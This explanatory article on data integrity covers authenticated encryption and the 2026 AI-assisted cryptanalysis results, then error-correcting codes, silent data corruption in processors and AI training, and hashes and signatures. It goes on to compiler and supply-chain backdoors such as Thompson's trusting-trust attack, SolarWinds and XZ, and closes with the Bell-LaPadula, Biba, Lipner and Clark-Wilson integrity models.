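Modern designs combine encryption and the integrity check into one operation, called authenticated encryption, so programmers can't apply them in the wrong order. TLS 1.3, the version of the web's encryption protocol that the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2018, allows only authenticated encryption. Earlier versions let a browser and a server agree on older combinations, which attackers exploited. TLS also numbers the pieces of data sent over a connection and includes the numbers in the check, so an attacker can't reorder or repeat pieces within that connection.

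The encryption that Raghavan and Schneier credit with securing confidentiality therefore already protects integrity in part. Their claim that integrity remains to be addressed makes most sense if it refers to corruption outside the encrypted channel.

### What encryption leaves exposed

Data can still be corrupted before encryption or after decryption. Malicious software on a customer's laptop can read a balance after decryption, or change a payment before encryption so that the bank receives a false order with a valid tag. An authorised clerk's typing error gets a valid tag too. Encryption also does little to hide who is communicating with whom, or roughly how much data they are sending.

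Attackers mostly go for these softer targets. A commentator in Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* said they "very rarely attack the cryptography itself, even bad cryptography", and target the implementation instead. Implementation errors are common enough that Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos Preview found them in several major cryptographic libraries, according to *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

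Encryption also relies on mathematical problems that nobody has proved to be hard. If every problem whose answers are easy to check were also easy to solve, which computer scientists write as P = NP, no cipher with a short key would be secure in principle. Knodel (2026) points out in *How to Respond* that the practical effect would depend on how efficient the solutions were. A proof that P ≠ NP would not be enough to show that encryption is secure, because encryption needs problems that are hard for nearly every randomly chosen key, and P ≠ NP implies only that some instances are hard.

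### The findings of 2026

Cryptographers were already replacing some of their assumptions when AI models began to test them. A large quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the most widely used public-key methods. In 2024 NIST published "post-quantum" standards meant to resist such a computer, including ML-KEM, which lets two parties agree on a key, and ML-DSA, which is used for digital signatures.

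HAWK was a candidate for an additional signature standard and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Its security depends on a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain extra symmetry in such a grid would permit an attack, but not whether anyone could find one in HAWK's. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos had found one in about 60 hours, for about $100,000, working with a researcher who was not a lattice specialist. This cut the estimated work of recovering a key for the smallest version from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. Recovering larger keys was still impractical, but HAWK would have needed keys twice as long to regain its intended strength, which would have removed much of its appeal. According to qtonicquantum, its designers had known of the attack since June and withdrew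 the scheme 17 hours after the public announcement. No deployed system used it.

Green's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that anyone could confirm the HAWK attack by running the code and watching it recover keys. Mythos's other main result, which sped up the best attack on a weakened form of AES, the standard cipher for bulk data, by 200 to 800 times, was harder to check. The weakened form has seven rounds of scrambling instead of the usual ten, and the attack is still wholly impractical because it needs the encryptions of 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages. The model found the faster attack in a week, and two researchers then spent nearly a month convincing themselves that it was right.

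On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices, one of which concerns ML-KEM and ML-DSA directly. Roughly, an attacker on these standards sees a table of numbers A and a list b = As + e, where e is a list of small random errors, and must find the secret s. Without the errors, school algebra would be enough to find s. To keep keys short, the standards build A from blocks with a regular algebraic pattern, and the paper gives a quantum algorithm that exploits this pattern. For a fixed number of blocks, its running time is n raised to some multiple of log n, where n is the size of a block. That grows far more slowly than the exponential time cryptographers had expected.

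The standards keep n at 256 and gain strength by adding blocks. At that size n raised to log₂ n is 2⁶⁴, but the formula leaves out a constant that multiplies the exponent, so the attack needs far more operations than that. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) includes a panel's estimate that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* describes the panel as 21 independent cryptographers. Older attacks need far fewer operations but are still infeasible. The panel expected the method to improve. It advised organisations to continue the switch to post-quantum schemes, to combine schemes that depend on different mathematics, and to build systems that let them replace a scheme quickly.

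After assessing the results, NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it "remains confident" in its standards. Anthropic was a little more guarded. *A complete nothingburger* (The Block, 2026) reported that the company had less long-term confidence in patterned lattices than before, and more in unpatterned ones, which its other three papers support. The panel also mentioned separate attacks on patterned lattices that need no quantum computer and draw on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. That hypothesis held that certain logic problems take exponential time in the worst case, and a good deal of theory relied on it.

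On 2 December the NSA, America's signals-intelligence agency, and two other federal bodies announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography already in use, but saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said that the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. Both companies brought forward their own switch to post-quantum cryptography, which had been several years off, to the first half of 2027.

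Outsiders can't yet judge how serious this is. According to the timeline in thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, Google and Mozilla announced on 3 December that they were moving away from P-256, a widely used elliptic curve. This is only a hint about where the problem lies.

The findings weaken the case that confidentiality is a mature field less than they might seem to. Shannon's and Goldwasser and Micali's definitions do not depend on any particular hard problem, so when one problem proves easier than expected, engineers can replace it and keep the rest. Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there "could not be a better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis" because the replacement was already under way. His view assumes that the models don't undermine all the hard problems at once. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*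 reports that NIST will publish a quicker timetable for retiring the old algorithms, with no dates so far.

Replacing a cipher doesn't protect secrets already sent under it, because an attacker can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it when advances in mathematics or computers make that possible. Integrity is less vulnerable to later attacks. Someone who learns to forge a bank's authentication tags in 2030 can't use them to alter a payment that the bank checked and settled in 2026.

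## How do computers detect that data, software or a calculation has been altered?

Authentication codes protect a message between two parties who share a key. Most of the time, though, data is on disks, in memory or inside processors, where damage usually comes from faults rather than attacks. Engineers guard against these faults by storing a few extra bits calculated from the data, which no longer match it if it is damaged.

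### Parity and Hamming's code

The simplest check is a parity bit. To protect 1011, the sender adds one bit that makes the number of 1s even, giving 10111. If a bit flips on the way, the receiver counts an odd number of 1s and detects the error. The receiver can't tell which bit flipped, though, and it misses the error if two bits flip.

Richard Hamming of Bell Telephone Laboratories ran weekend calculations on a relay computer that abandoned a job whenever it detected an error. He thought a machine that could detect an error ought to be able to find and fix it, and in 1950 he published a code for doing so. The code puts four data bits in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 of a seven-bit word. The sender sets the check bits in positions 1, 2 and 4 so that each of three groups holds an even number of 1s: positions 1, 3, 5 and 7; positions 2, 3, 6 and 7; and positions 4, 5, 6 and 7. If the data is 1011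 and position 6 flips in transit, the receiver finds an odd number of 1s in the second and third groups. The check bits for those groups are in positions 2 and 4, which add up to 6, the position of the error, so the receiver flips that bit back.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role | check | check | data | check | data | data | data |
| Sent | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
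| Received | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The receiver recounts and finds that the group for check bit 1 is still even, but the groups for bits 2 and 4 are odd. Adding 2 and 4 gives 6, the position of the error, and flipping that bit back restores the data. The method works because each position belongs to a different combination of groups.

This code assumes a single flip. If positions 1 and 6 both flip, all three groups come out odd, and the receiver wrongly flips position 7. One more check bit covering the whole word lets the receiver tell two flips from one. Server memory typically uses a longer version of this code, with 8 check bits for every 64 bits of data, which corrects one flip and detects two. Three or more flips can get past such a code, and it can't catch an error that arises during a calculation (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026, *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability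 Challenge in LLM Training*). Calculation errors usually affect more than one bit. In more than three million hours of simulated faults in a data-centre chip, single-bit flips were a minority of the bit errors (*The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, 2026).

### Checksums and the end-to-end argument

For a large file, detecting damage and fetching another copy is more efficient than correcting every word. TCP, the internet's main transport protocol, adds up the data in 16-bit pieces and sends the total along. A sum is the same in any order, so this check cannot detect that two pieces have swapped places. Disks and network cards generally use a cyclic redundancy check, which works like keeping the remainder from a long division and depends on the order of the data.

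A checksum detects errors only on the part of the data's path that it covers. In the early 1980s, a network at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used a checksum to check each packet on every hop between gateways, the computers that joined its local networks. Programmers assumed that this made transmission reliable. But one gateway developed a fault and swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes while copying data between its own buffers, where no checksum covered it. Source files of an operating system repeatedly passed through that gateway, and their owners eventually had to repair them by hand from old printed listings.

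*End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) uses the transfer of a file from computer A to computer B to support a general principle. The disk may return wrong data, a program may make a copying mistake, a processor or its memory may glitch, the network may lose or alter packets, and either computer may crash. A perfect network would remove only one of these threats. The paper instead proposes storing a checksum with the file. After B writes its copy to disk, it reads the copy back, recomputes the checksum and sends it to A, which restarts the transfer if the two checksums differ. Only the program at the two ends can make this check, because only it covers the whole route.

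Checks at lower levels still save time. If a network loses one message in a hundred, a file of 500 messages will arrive complete only about once in 150 attempts, so resending the lost messages is much faster than resending the whole file. Saltzer and colleagues treat such checks as a way to improve performance, because the comparison at the ends determines whether the copy is correct.

### Corruption on disks

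Storage companies have applied the same idea to disks, which has let them count errors that the disks never report. In *An Analysis of Data Corruption in the Storage Stack*, Bairavasundaram, Goodson and colleagues (2008) studied 1.53 million disks over 41 months in systems made by Network Appliance, where Goodson worked. The systems kept a separate checksum for each 4-kilobyte block, checked it on every read, and found about 400,000 blocks that did not match their checksums.

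The damage was concentrated on 3,855 disks, or about one in 400. Cheaper disks were much more likely to develop mismatches than expensive ones (0.86% against 0.065%). Half of the affected disks had three mismatches or fewer, while one had 33,000. Mismatches on different disks in the same system were not independent (see the discussion of replication). About 8% of mismatches were found while a system was rebuilding lost data from its surviving disks, when there may be no good copy left to restore from.

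A checksum stored beside the data also misses some errors. Occasionally a disk reports that it has saved a block when it has saved nothing, so the old block remains with its old checksum, and the two match. Network Appliance's systems therefore also recorded which file each block belonged to, which exposes the error if the old block came from a different file.

### Processors that miscalculate

If a processor adds numbers incorrectly and the system then computes a checksum of the result, the checksum will match the wrong answer. Engineers call such undetected errors silent data corruption.

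*Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) describes how files went missing from a database at Facebook, now Meta. A program calculated each file's size before decompressing it, and when the result was occasionally zero, it skipped the file as empty. After a long search by several teams, engineers traced the problem to core 59 of one machine's processor. The core returned 0 every time it calculated the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³, which is 156, although it correctly returned 142 for 1.1⁵². The machine's logs recorded no fault.

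Facebook then tested hundreds of thousands of machines and found hundreds of processors with such defects. Earlier research had mostly treated silent errors as random events caused by radiation, at a rate of about one in a million, but the errors Facebook found were repeatable and far more common. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) reports a few "mercurial" cores per several thousand machines at Google. Infobae's *Los fallos "silenciosos" de los chips ponen a prueba a los fabricantes* (2026) cites a University of Athens estimate of one processor in a thousand at Meta, Google and Alibaba, even though manufacturers catch 95% to 99% of faults before sale. These figures are probably too low, because a test finds a defect only if it uses the numbers that trigger it.

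### Silent errors in AI training

Training a large AI model is more exposed to silent data corruption than almost any other computing job. Thousands of graphics processors (GPUs) calculate for weeks or months and pool their results at every step, so one chip's error can reach the whole model. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days of training its Llama 3 model to silent corruption, and that Google estimated one such event every week or two while training Gemini.

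Ma and colleagues obtained 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn because of silent errors. They trained identical models on each faulty machine and a healthy one, with every source of randomness fixed, so that any difference had to come from the hardware. During training from scratch, the loss, a measure of the model's error, was nearly identical on both machines, but the models' internal numbers diverged. When the team gave a finished model further training on question-answering tasks, results from most of the faulty machines differed from the healthy machine's no more than reshuffling the training data would have changed them. But on one faulty machine, the loss jumped near the end of training on one task, and the model's accuracy fell to zero, compared with 91% on the healthy machine.

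Altenbernd and colleagues found a similar mixture when they deliberately flipped bits during model training, much more often than real faults would. Only flips in the bits that set a number's order of magnitude measurably affected the loss. Faults did the most damage in the part of each training step that calculates how to adjust the model. Recomputing the latest step whenever the numbers looked suspicious was enough to limit the harm.

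The largest studies come from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million monitored GPU-hours of the company's training. That is about one incident per two million GPU-hours, or one every eight days on 10,000 GPUs, which is close to Google's estimate. Only three of the incidents caused a visible failure. The GPU maker's diagnostic tests caught two of the eight faulty machines that the team retested.

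Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, examined 23 defective GPUs at the same company and found that standard tests missed more than 60% of such devices. Only a quarter of the errors appeared before the chips went into service, and 40% appeared about a year later, as circuits wore out, so testing chips on arrival is not enough. Zheng and colleagues rule out memory as the source of the errors because error-correcting codes protect it, but Lei and colleagues traced one incident to a single flipped bit in memory that the code should have caught.

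Running every calculation twice would catch most of these errors and would double the cost. A cheaper check uses the algebra of matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the work. If C = AB, then adding up each row of C must give the same result as multiplying A by the row totals of B. For example:

- A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8).
- Their product C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), with row totals of 41 and 93.
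- The row totals of B are 11 and 15, and multiplying A by them gives 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93.

If the processor had produced 23 instead of 22, the totals would have disagreed. Multiplying two n × n matrices the ordinary way takes about n³ steps, while the check takes only about n².

AI training uses low-precision numbers, however, so rounding makes the totals disagree slightly even on a healthy chip, and Ma and colleagues found such checks unreliable. Lei and colleagues add up the totals in higher precision and treat a mismatch only as a sign of a possible fault. When the GPU is next idle, their system repeats the calculation and compares the two results bit for bit. Training software already repeats some calculations to save memory, and the system found 12 of the 18 incidents by comparing those repeats. Checking only a sample of the multiplications limited the slowdown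 in training to 0.86%. The team knows of one faulty GPU that the system missed, in a part of the model it did not cover.

*TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that protects only the most vulnerable calculations, with an overhead of 1.65% to 6.76% on two small models. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) reports that the rate of training failures on Meta's newer AMD chips has more than halved from its peak as engineers fixed several problems, including silent corruption.

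### Why a checksum doesn't stop an attacker

All of these methods rely on damage being accidental, because an accident doesn't adjust the checksum to match. Suppose a payment order carries a simple sum of its digits. A thief who raises the amount from 100 to 900 adds 8 to the sum, but can hide the change by reducing other digits by a total of 8, perhaps in a reference number, or by writing in the new sum. Cyclic redundancy checks have the same weakness, because anyone can calculate them.

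A cryptographic hash function makes the first of these tricks impractical. It turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, 256 bits long in the widely used SHA-256, and nobody should be able to find two files with the same fingerprint. Finding a second file to match a given fingerprint by trial and error would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts. Finding any two files with the same fingerprint would take about 2¹²⁸, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of files tried.

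That second figure matters because an attacker can prepare a harmless file and a malicious one with the same fingerprint, get somebody to approve the harmless one, and then swap them. Hash functions, like ciphers, rest on unproved assumptions, and some hash functions have failed. In 2004 researchers produced different files with the same fingerprint under the hash function MD5. In 2012 spyware called Flame passed itself off as a Microsoft update with a certificate forged using an MD5 match.

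Checking a hash won't reveal tampering if the attacker has replaced the hash too. If a website publishes a program and its hash on the same page, someone who breaks into the site can change both. The user needs to get the hash from somewhere the attacker can't reach.

Hash trees, which Ralph Merkle invented in 1979, reduce how much data the user has to get from a trusted source. Suppose a file has eight blocks. The system hashes each block, then hashes the eight results in pairs to make four, those in pairs to make two, and the last two to make one, called the root. A user who has the right root can check block 3 with only three other hashes: that of block 4, that of blocks 1 and 2 together, and that of blocks 5 to 8 together. The user hashes block 3, combines the result with these three in the right order, and checks that the final hash matches the root. For a billion blocks, 30 hashes are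 enough. The file system ZFS stores each block's checksum one level up in such a tree, so if the disk fails to save a new version of a block, the old contents won't match the checksum. Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to source code, also links its records by hash, so rewriting an old version changes the identifiers of everything after it.

The root itself still has to come from someone the user trusts, and a digital signature can show that it did. In a toy version of the RSA scheme, the public key is the pair 33 and 3, and the secret key is 7. To sign a hash of 2, the key's owner divides 2⁷ by 33 and keeps the remainder, 29. Anyone can check the signature by dividing 29³ by 33, which leaves 2 again. A forger needs the 7 to sign a different hash, and can easily work it out from the factors of 33. Real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, which are much harder to factor. A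 signature therefore shows that whoever held the secret key signed exactly this file.

### Clean source code, corrupt program

A compiler is a program that turns the source code programmers write into the binary instructions a computer runs. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), that reading a program's source code and compiling it oneself isn't enough to establish that the program can be trusted.

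The C compiler is written in C, so each version compiles the next. Thompson began with a harmless example. To teach the compiler that \v means a vertical tab, a programmer first has to write the tab's code number, 11, in the source. After compiling that version, the programmer can replace the 11 with \v, because the new binary already contains the number. The number no longer appears in the source, but every later compiler still contains it.

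A back door can persist in the same way. Thompson altered the compiler so that, whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a secret password that would open any account. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have spotted this, so he added a second alteration that made the compiler insert both whenever it compiled itself. He could then delete them from the source, leaving traces only in the binary.

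Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He credited the idea to an Air Force critique of an earlier system's security. According to *Trusting Trust*, a set of notes on the lecture, he later confirmed that he had carried out the attack internally, and a colleague noticed because a small bug made the compiler grow by one byte each time it compiled itself. Criminals have since used cruder versions. wiert.me's *Ken Thompson* (2016) lists attacks through the programming tools Delphi in 2009 and Apple's Xcode in 2015.

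The attackers behind the SolarWinds breach of 2020 also left no sign of their change in the company's stored source code. They put a program on the server that built Orion, SolarWinds' network-monitoring product. During a build, the program replaced one source file with a copy containing a back door, then restored the original. SolarWinds signed the result with its own key, as it did with every release, and customers' computers accepted the update because the signature was genuine. The attackers then broke into about 100 companies and nine American federal agencies. The security company FireEye, one of the victims, discovered the back door in December 2020, about nine months after the first infected release.

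### Checking how software was built

The computer scientist David A. Wheeler developed an answer to Thompson called diverse double-compiling. A tester compiles the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler. The resulting compiler should behave like the suspect one, but its binary will differ because the unrelated compiler generates different instructions. The tester then uses this new compiler to compile the same source again. If the suspect binary has not been tampered with, the second output should match it bit for bit, because compilers that behave identically produce identical output. A hidden back door is one possible explanation for a mismatch.

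The test depends on the unrelated compiler not containing the same trap, much as replication depends on copies not failing together. Wheeler demonstrated it on GCC, a major open-source compiler, but few people run it routinely. In 2023, the makers of the Guix operating system showed another approach by building their software from source, starting with a binary of only 357 bytes. A person can inspect a binary that small, but the process still needs an existing operating system to run on.

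Double-compiling works only if the same source always gives the same binary, but ordinary builds often differ because they record the date or depend on the order of files on a disk. Builds without such differences are called reproducible, and they let anyone with the source rebuild a program and compare it with the official copy. The Linux distribution Debian has worked on this since 2013, and in its tests well over 90% of packages now match. Tor Browser and Bitcoin's main software also have reproducible builds. Few users rebuild anything, so the protection depends on a small number of volunteers who do. Outsiders can't rebuild closed-source software such as Orion, but after the attack SolarWinds began building its software in separate environments and comparing the results.

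Signed build records require less work from the user. Google introduced a scheme called SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) in 2021, and an industry foundation now maintains it. Under SLSA, the build service issues a provenance record, which includes the program's hash and identifies its source code and the service that built it. The first level requires only that the record exist, and the second requires the service to sign it. The third also requires the service to isolate builds from each other and prevent them from accessing the signing key, which would have made an attack like the one on Orion harder. The main public libraries of JavaScript and Python packages, npm and PyPI, accept such records, but publishing one is optional and many packages still have none.

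Hashes, signatures and build records can show that a file has not changed since a known point and that it came from the holder of a known key, but not that the file was right to begin with. The same is true of signed AI models and datasets. In early 2024 a contributor using the name Jia Tan, who had spent more than two years gaining the trust of the project behind the compression tool XZ Utils, released versions containing a back door. The signatures were genuine, and anyone rebuilding the program from the release would have reproduced the back door. A build record linking the release to the public code might have exposed part of it, because one file that activated the back door was in the release but not in the public code. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the back door after noticing that logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than they should.

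## What rules did the Biba and Clark–Wilson models propose?

Hashes and signatures don't determine who may change a file, or whether a program that has just read untrusted data should still be allowed to write to a bank's ledger. The first systematic rules on these questions came from American military research in the 1970s, which began with the problem of keeping secrets.

### The reference monitor

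In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, because running separate machines for each level of secrecy was slow and expensive. It asked a panel of experts how to make that safe. The panel concluded that no system on the market could do this safely (Anderson, 1972, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*). Its main worry was that a user with a legitimate account could write a program to take over the operating system. Every known attempt by expert teams to break into existing systems this way had succeeded, and repairing the holes they found gave no assurance that there were no others.

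The panel recommended building systems around a reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to use a file, a device or another program against a list of what it may do. The part of the system that does this checking has to meet three requirements:

1. It must be tamper-proof, because an attacker who can alter the checker can switch off the protection.
2. It must check every access. If some programs can skip the check, those programs become part of the security machinery and have to meet the same standards.
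3. It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

Anderson applied these requirements to a Honeywell computer running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the operating system, which handled the program's input and output, mostly ran with that check suspended. That broke the second requirement. Treating the whole operating system as the checker didn't solve the problem, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many for anyone to test completely.

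A reference monitor enforces only the policy its owners give it. It also relies on correct user identification and working hardware, so it offers no protection against a stolen password or a processor that miscalculates.

### Rules for keeping secrets

In 1973 David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of the MITRE Corporation, a research contractor to the American government, wrote the military's policy on secrets as rules that a reference monitor could enforce. Their model labels every file with a classification and every program with the clearance of the person running it. Let c(S) be the secrecy level of a program S, and c(O) that of a file or other object O. Then:

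- S may read O only if c(O) ≤ c(S), so nobody reads up.
- S may write to O only if c(S) ≤ c(O), so nobody writes down.

The rule against reading up matches how offices already handled paper documents. *Security Policies*, a survey by Ross Anderson (not the James Anderson of the Air Force study), Stajano and Lee, explains that the rule against writing down was a response to malicious code. The rule seems odd at first, since an officer with a Secret clearance should be able to write an unclassified memo. But suppose someone without a clearance leaves a useful-looking program where an officer will run it. The program runs with the officer's access, so it can read secret files. If it could also write unclassified files, it could copy the secrets to a place where its author could collect them. The rule against writing down blocks this copying regardless of the program's purpose.

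Labels can also carry categories, such as "crypto". One label is at least as high as another only if its level is at least as high and it includes all of the other's categories. A reader with a Top Secret clearance but no crypto category therefore can't read a document marked Secret, crypto. Some pairs of labels can't be ranked against each other, and no information may pass between them in either direction.

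These rules do not protect integrity. They stop an uncleared program from reading a Top Secret file but let it write to one, because writing to a higher level reveals no secrets.

### What Biba meant by integrity

K. J. Biba, also at MITRE, considered who may change what. His report for the Air Force, *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), uses a database of interstate transport routes as an example. Many unimportant programs consult the database, so nearly everyone should be able to read it. The military's logistics programs would depend on it in a national emergency, so hardly anyone should be able to change it. No secrecy level gives both results. A low level lets everyone at that level change the database, while a high one hides it from most of the people who need it.

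Biba started from the dictionary, where a person of integrity is one who holds to a code of values, though not necessarily a good one. Similarly, a subsystem (some group of programs and data) has integrity if it "can be trusted to adhere to a well-defined code of behavior". Someone outside the system has to establish beforehand whether that behaviour is good, for instance by proving the program correct. The integrity rules then have to stop anyone from altering the subsystem so that it behaves differently. For Biba, one-way information flow was a means to this end, though Sandhu's list of definitions gives it as Biba's idea of integrity.

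Biba focused on threats from outside a program and left the program's own mistakes to program verification. His rules would have allowed CrowdStrike's update, which was a mistake by a supplier that its customers trusted.

Biba divided outside threats into direct and indirect ones, and compared them to threats to a person's life. An assassin may attack with a knife or poison the victim's food. Similarly, a hostile program may overwrite another program's files, or its author may supply a subroutine that other programs run. Indirect threats are harder to block because the victim program itself reads the subroutine, and nothing looks like an attack.

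Each program and each object therefore gets an integrity level, written i(S) or i(O), separate from its secrecy level. An object's level depends on how much damage someone could do by sabotaging it. A person's level follows from their clearance, on the reasoning that somebody trusted not to leak information is unlikely to corrupt it maliciously. Purdue University's lecture *Integrity: Biba* distinguishes two things a file's level can express, importance and quality. A spy's report may be highly sensitive but unreliable, and an important file may be in a poor state.

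### Strict integrity, the low-water mark and rings

Biba proposed several policies that share two rules. A program may write only to objects at its own integrity level or lower, and it may call only programs at its own level or lower, because calling a program influences what that program does. The policies differ in what happens when a program reads something at a lower integrity level than its own.

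| Policy | S may read O | Effect of reading on S |
|---|---|---|
| Strict integrity | only if i(S) ≤ i(O) | none |
| Low-water mark | always | i(S) becomes min(i(S), i(O)) |
| Ring | always | none |

Suppose a high-integrity accounts program keeps a bank's high-integrity ledger, and a stranger sends a low-integrity email. Under strict integrity, the program can't open the email. Under the low-water mark, it can, but its level drops to low and it can no longer write to the ledger. Under the ring policy, which Biba named after a hardware protection mechanism in the Multics computer, the program can read the email and still write to the ledger, so the programmer must make sure that nothing in the email corrupts the accounts.

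Strict integrity reverses the rules of the secrecy model, forbidding reading down and writing up. Many organisations follow similar rules without having heard of Biba. Anderson and colleagues give the example of electricity companies, where the systems that dispatch power and read meters send data to the billing system but accept none from it.

### The theorem about chains

Corruption can pass through several programs. One might copy the stranger's email into a spreadsheet, another the spreadsheet into a summary, and a third the summary into the ledger. Biba proved that under strict integrity and under the low-water mark, no such chain of copies can carry information to a higher integrity level.

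He defined an information transfer path as a series of objects O₁, O₂, …, Oₙ₊₁ and a series of programs S₁, S₂, …, Sₙ, in which each program Sₖ reads Oₖ and then writes to Oₖ₊₁. The theorem states that if such a path exists, then

i(Oₙ₊₁) ≤ i(O₁).

Under strict integrity, no object on the path can have a higher integrity level than the first. S₁ was able to read O₁, so i(S₁) ≤ i(O₁). S₁ was also able to write to O₂, so i(O₂) ≤ i(S₁). Together these give i(O₂) ≤ i(O₁). The same two steps give i(O₃) ≤ i(O₂), and so on to the end of the path.

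Under the low-water mark policy, a program may read anything, but reading O₁ sets the program's level to the lower of its own level and O₁'s. So i(S₁) ≤ i(O₁) holds after the read, and the rest of the argument is unchanged, provided the program's level doesn't rise before it writes.

The theorem fails for the ring policy, because a high-integrity program may read a low-integrity file and write what it found into a high-integrity one. *Integrity Policies* (2009), a set of lecture slides from the University of Illinois, wrongly states that the theorem holds for this policy. Biba was clear that the ring policy gives no protection against indirect sabotage.

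Even where the theorem holds, it covers only information that passes from object to object. The Purdue lecture points out that a program can't leak a secret it has never read, but it can write nonsense into a file without reading anything. So the secrecy rules can treat every program as hostile, whereas integrity always depends on some trust in the programs at the top level.

### Biba's own complaint

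Biba found the low-water mark's behaviour "rather disagreeable" in practice. The files a program can change depend on what it has already read, which makes general-purpose programming awkward. A program can "sabotage (inadvertently) its own processing" by reading one low-integrity file and losing the right to write its intended output. Only restarting the program restores its level. The accounts program above would have finished its work if it had written to the ledger before opening the email.

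Biba considered letting the file's level fall instead. Any program could then write to any file, and the file would drop to the program's level if that was lower. This would make bad changes visible but not prevent them, and after enough careless writing everything would sink to the lowest level. A variant leaves the access rules alone and records, for each file, the least trusted information that could have influenced it. Biba thought this record might be useful among people who broadly trusted one another, though they would learn of corruption only after it happened.

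Biba recommended strict integrity to the Air Force. If a program tries to read something it shouldn't, the system refuses and the program carries on at its old level, so a mistake does little harm. The policy is also simple, which makes it easier to certify. Because it has the same mathematical form as the secrecy rules, engineers could verify both with the methods they were already using for secrecy.

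Under the policy, each folder needs at least the integrity level of everything inside it. A file's full name includes the folders above it, so anyone who can rename a folder can put a different file in the place of the right one. Biba also warned that the policy would be too cumbersome for some organisations and that it does very little about accidents. An authorised program with an error in it will sometimes make a plainly wrong change, and comparing integrity levels will not catch it.

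### Lipner tries the rules on a business

Steven Lipner had served on the Air Force panel and later worked for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation. *Non-Discretionery Controls for Commercial Applications* (Lipner, 1982) reported that several military systems were using the secrecy rules with "reasonable success", meaning that people accepted them and could still get their work done. Lipner asked whether such rules would suit an ordinary company's data processing.

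In *Lipner's Model*, Young lists what Lipner thought a company would want. Users run existing programs and don't write their own. Programmers develop and test software on a separate system, possibly with made-up data. Moving a program from development into production requires a special process that is controlled and audited. Managers and auditors can see the state of the system and its logs.

Lipner first tried to meet these demands with secrecy labels alone. According to the University of Illinois slides, the result was too rigid, because a developer couldn't run a program to repair a damaged production database. He then added Biba's strict integrity, so that every program and file carried two independent labels. Ray (2018) gives the combined rules:

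- S may read O only if c(S) ≥ c(O) and i(S) ≤ i(O).
- S may write to O only if c(S) ≤ c(O) and i(S) ≥ i(O).

The secrecy and integrity labels have to be independent. If a single label served both purposes, the secrecy rules would stop information from flowing down and the integrity rules would stop it from flowing up, so it could move only between items at the same level.

Here is part of Lipner's scheme, with his codes replaced by words. Each label consists of a level and, in brackets, any categories.

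| | Secrecy label | Integrity label |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | low (production) | low (production) |
| Application developer | low (development) | low (development) |
| Production data | low (production) | low (production) |
| Production programs | low (production) | operational (production) |
| Programming tools | low (none) | operational (development) |

An ordinary user has the same two labels as production data and so can read and change it. The user can run production programs, which counts as reading them, but can't alter them, because the programs have a higher integrity level, "operational". The user can't use the software development tools at all, because the user's integrity label contains the production category and the tools' label doesn't. Developers can use the tools, but the secrecy categories prevent them from accessing production data.

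The most important step in the scheme is putting a finished program into service, which requires changing the program's labels. Neither set of rules provides a way to do this, so Lipner gave a few system controllers a special "downgrade" privilege. Young calls the outcome acceptable but not entirely intuitive, and suggests that a new approach might be better.

### Clark and Wilson start from bookkeeping

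David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney presented such an approach in April 1987. A workshop met that October to discuss it, and NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* describes a policy based on well-formed transactions, an audit trail and separation of duties, which means splitting a task among several people. Businesses had used all three for centuries, and Clark and Wilson's contribution was to state them as rules for a computer.

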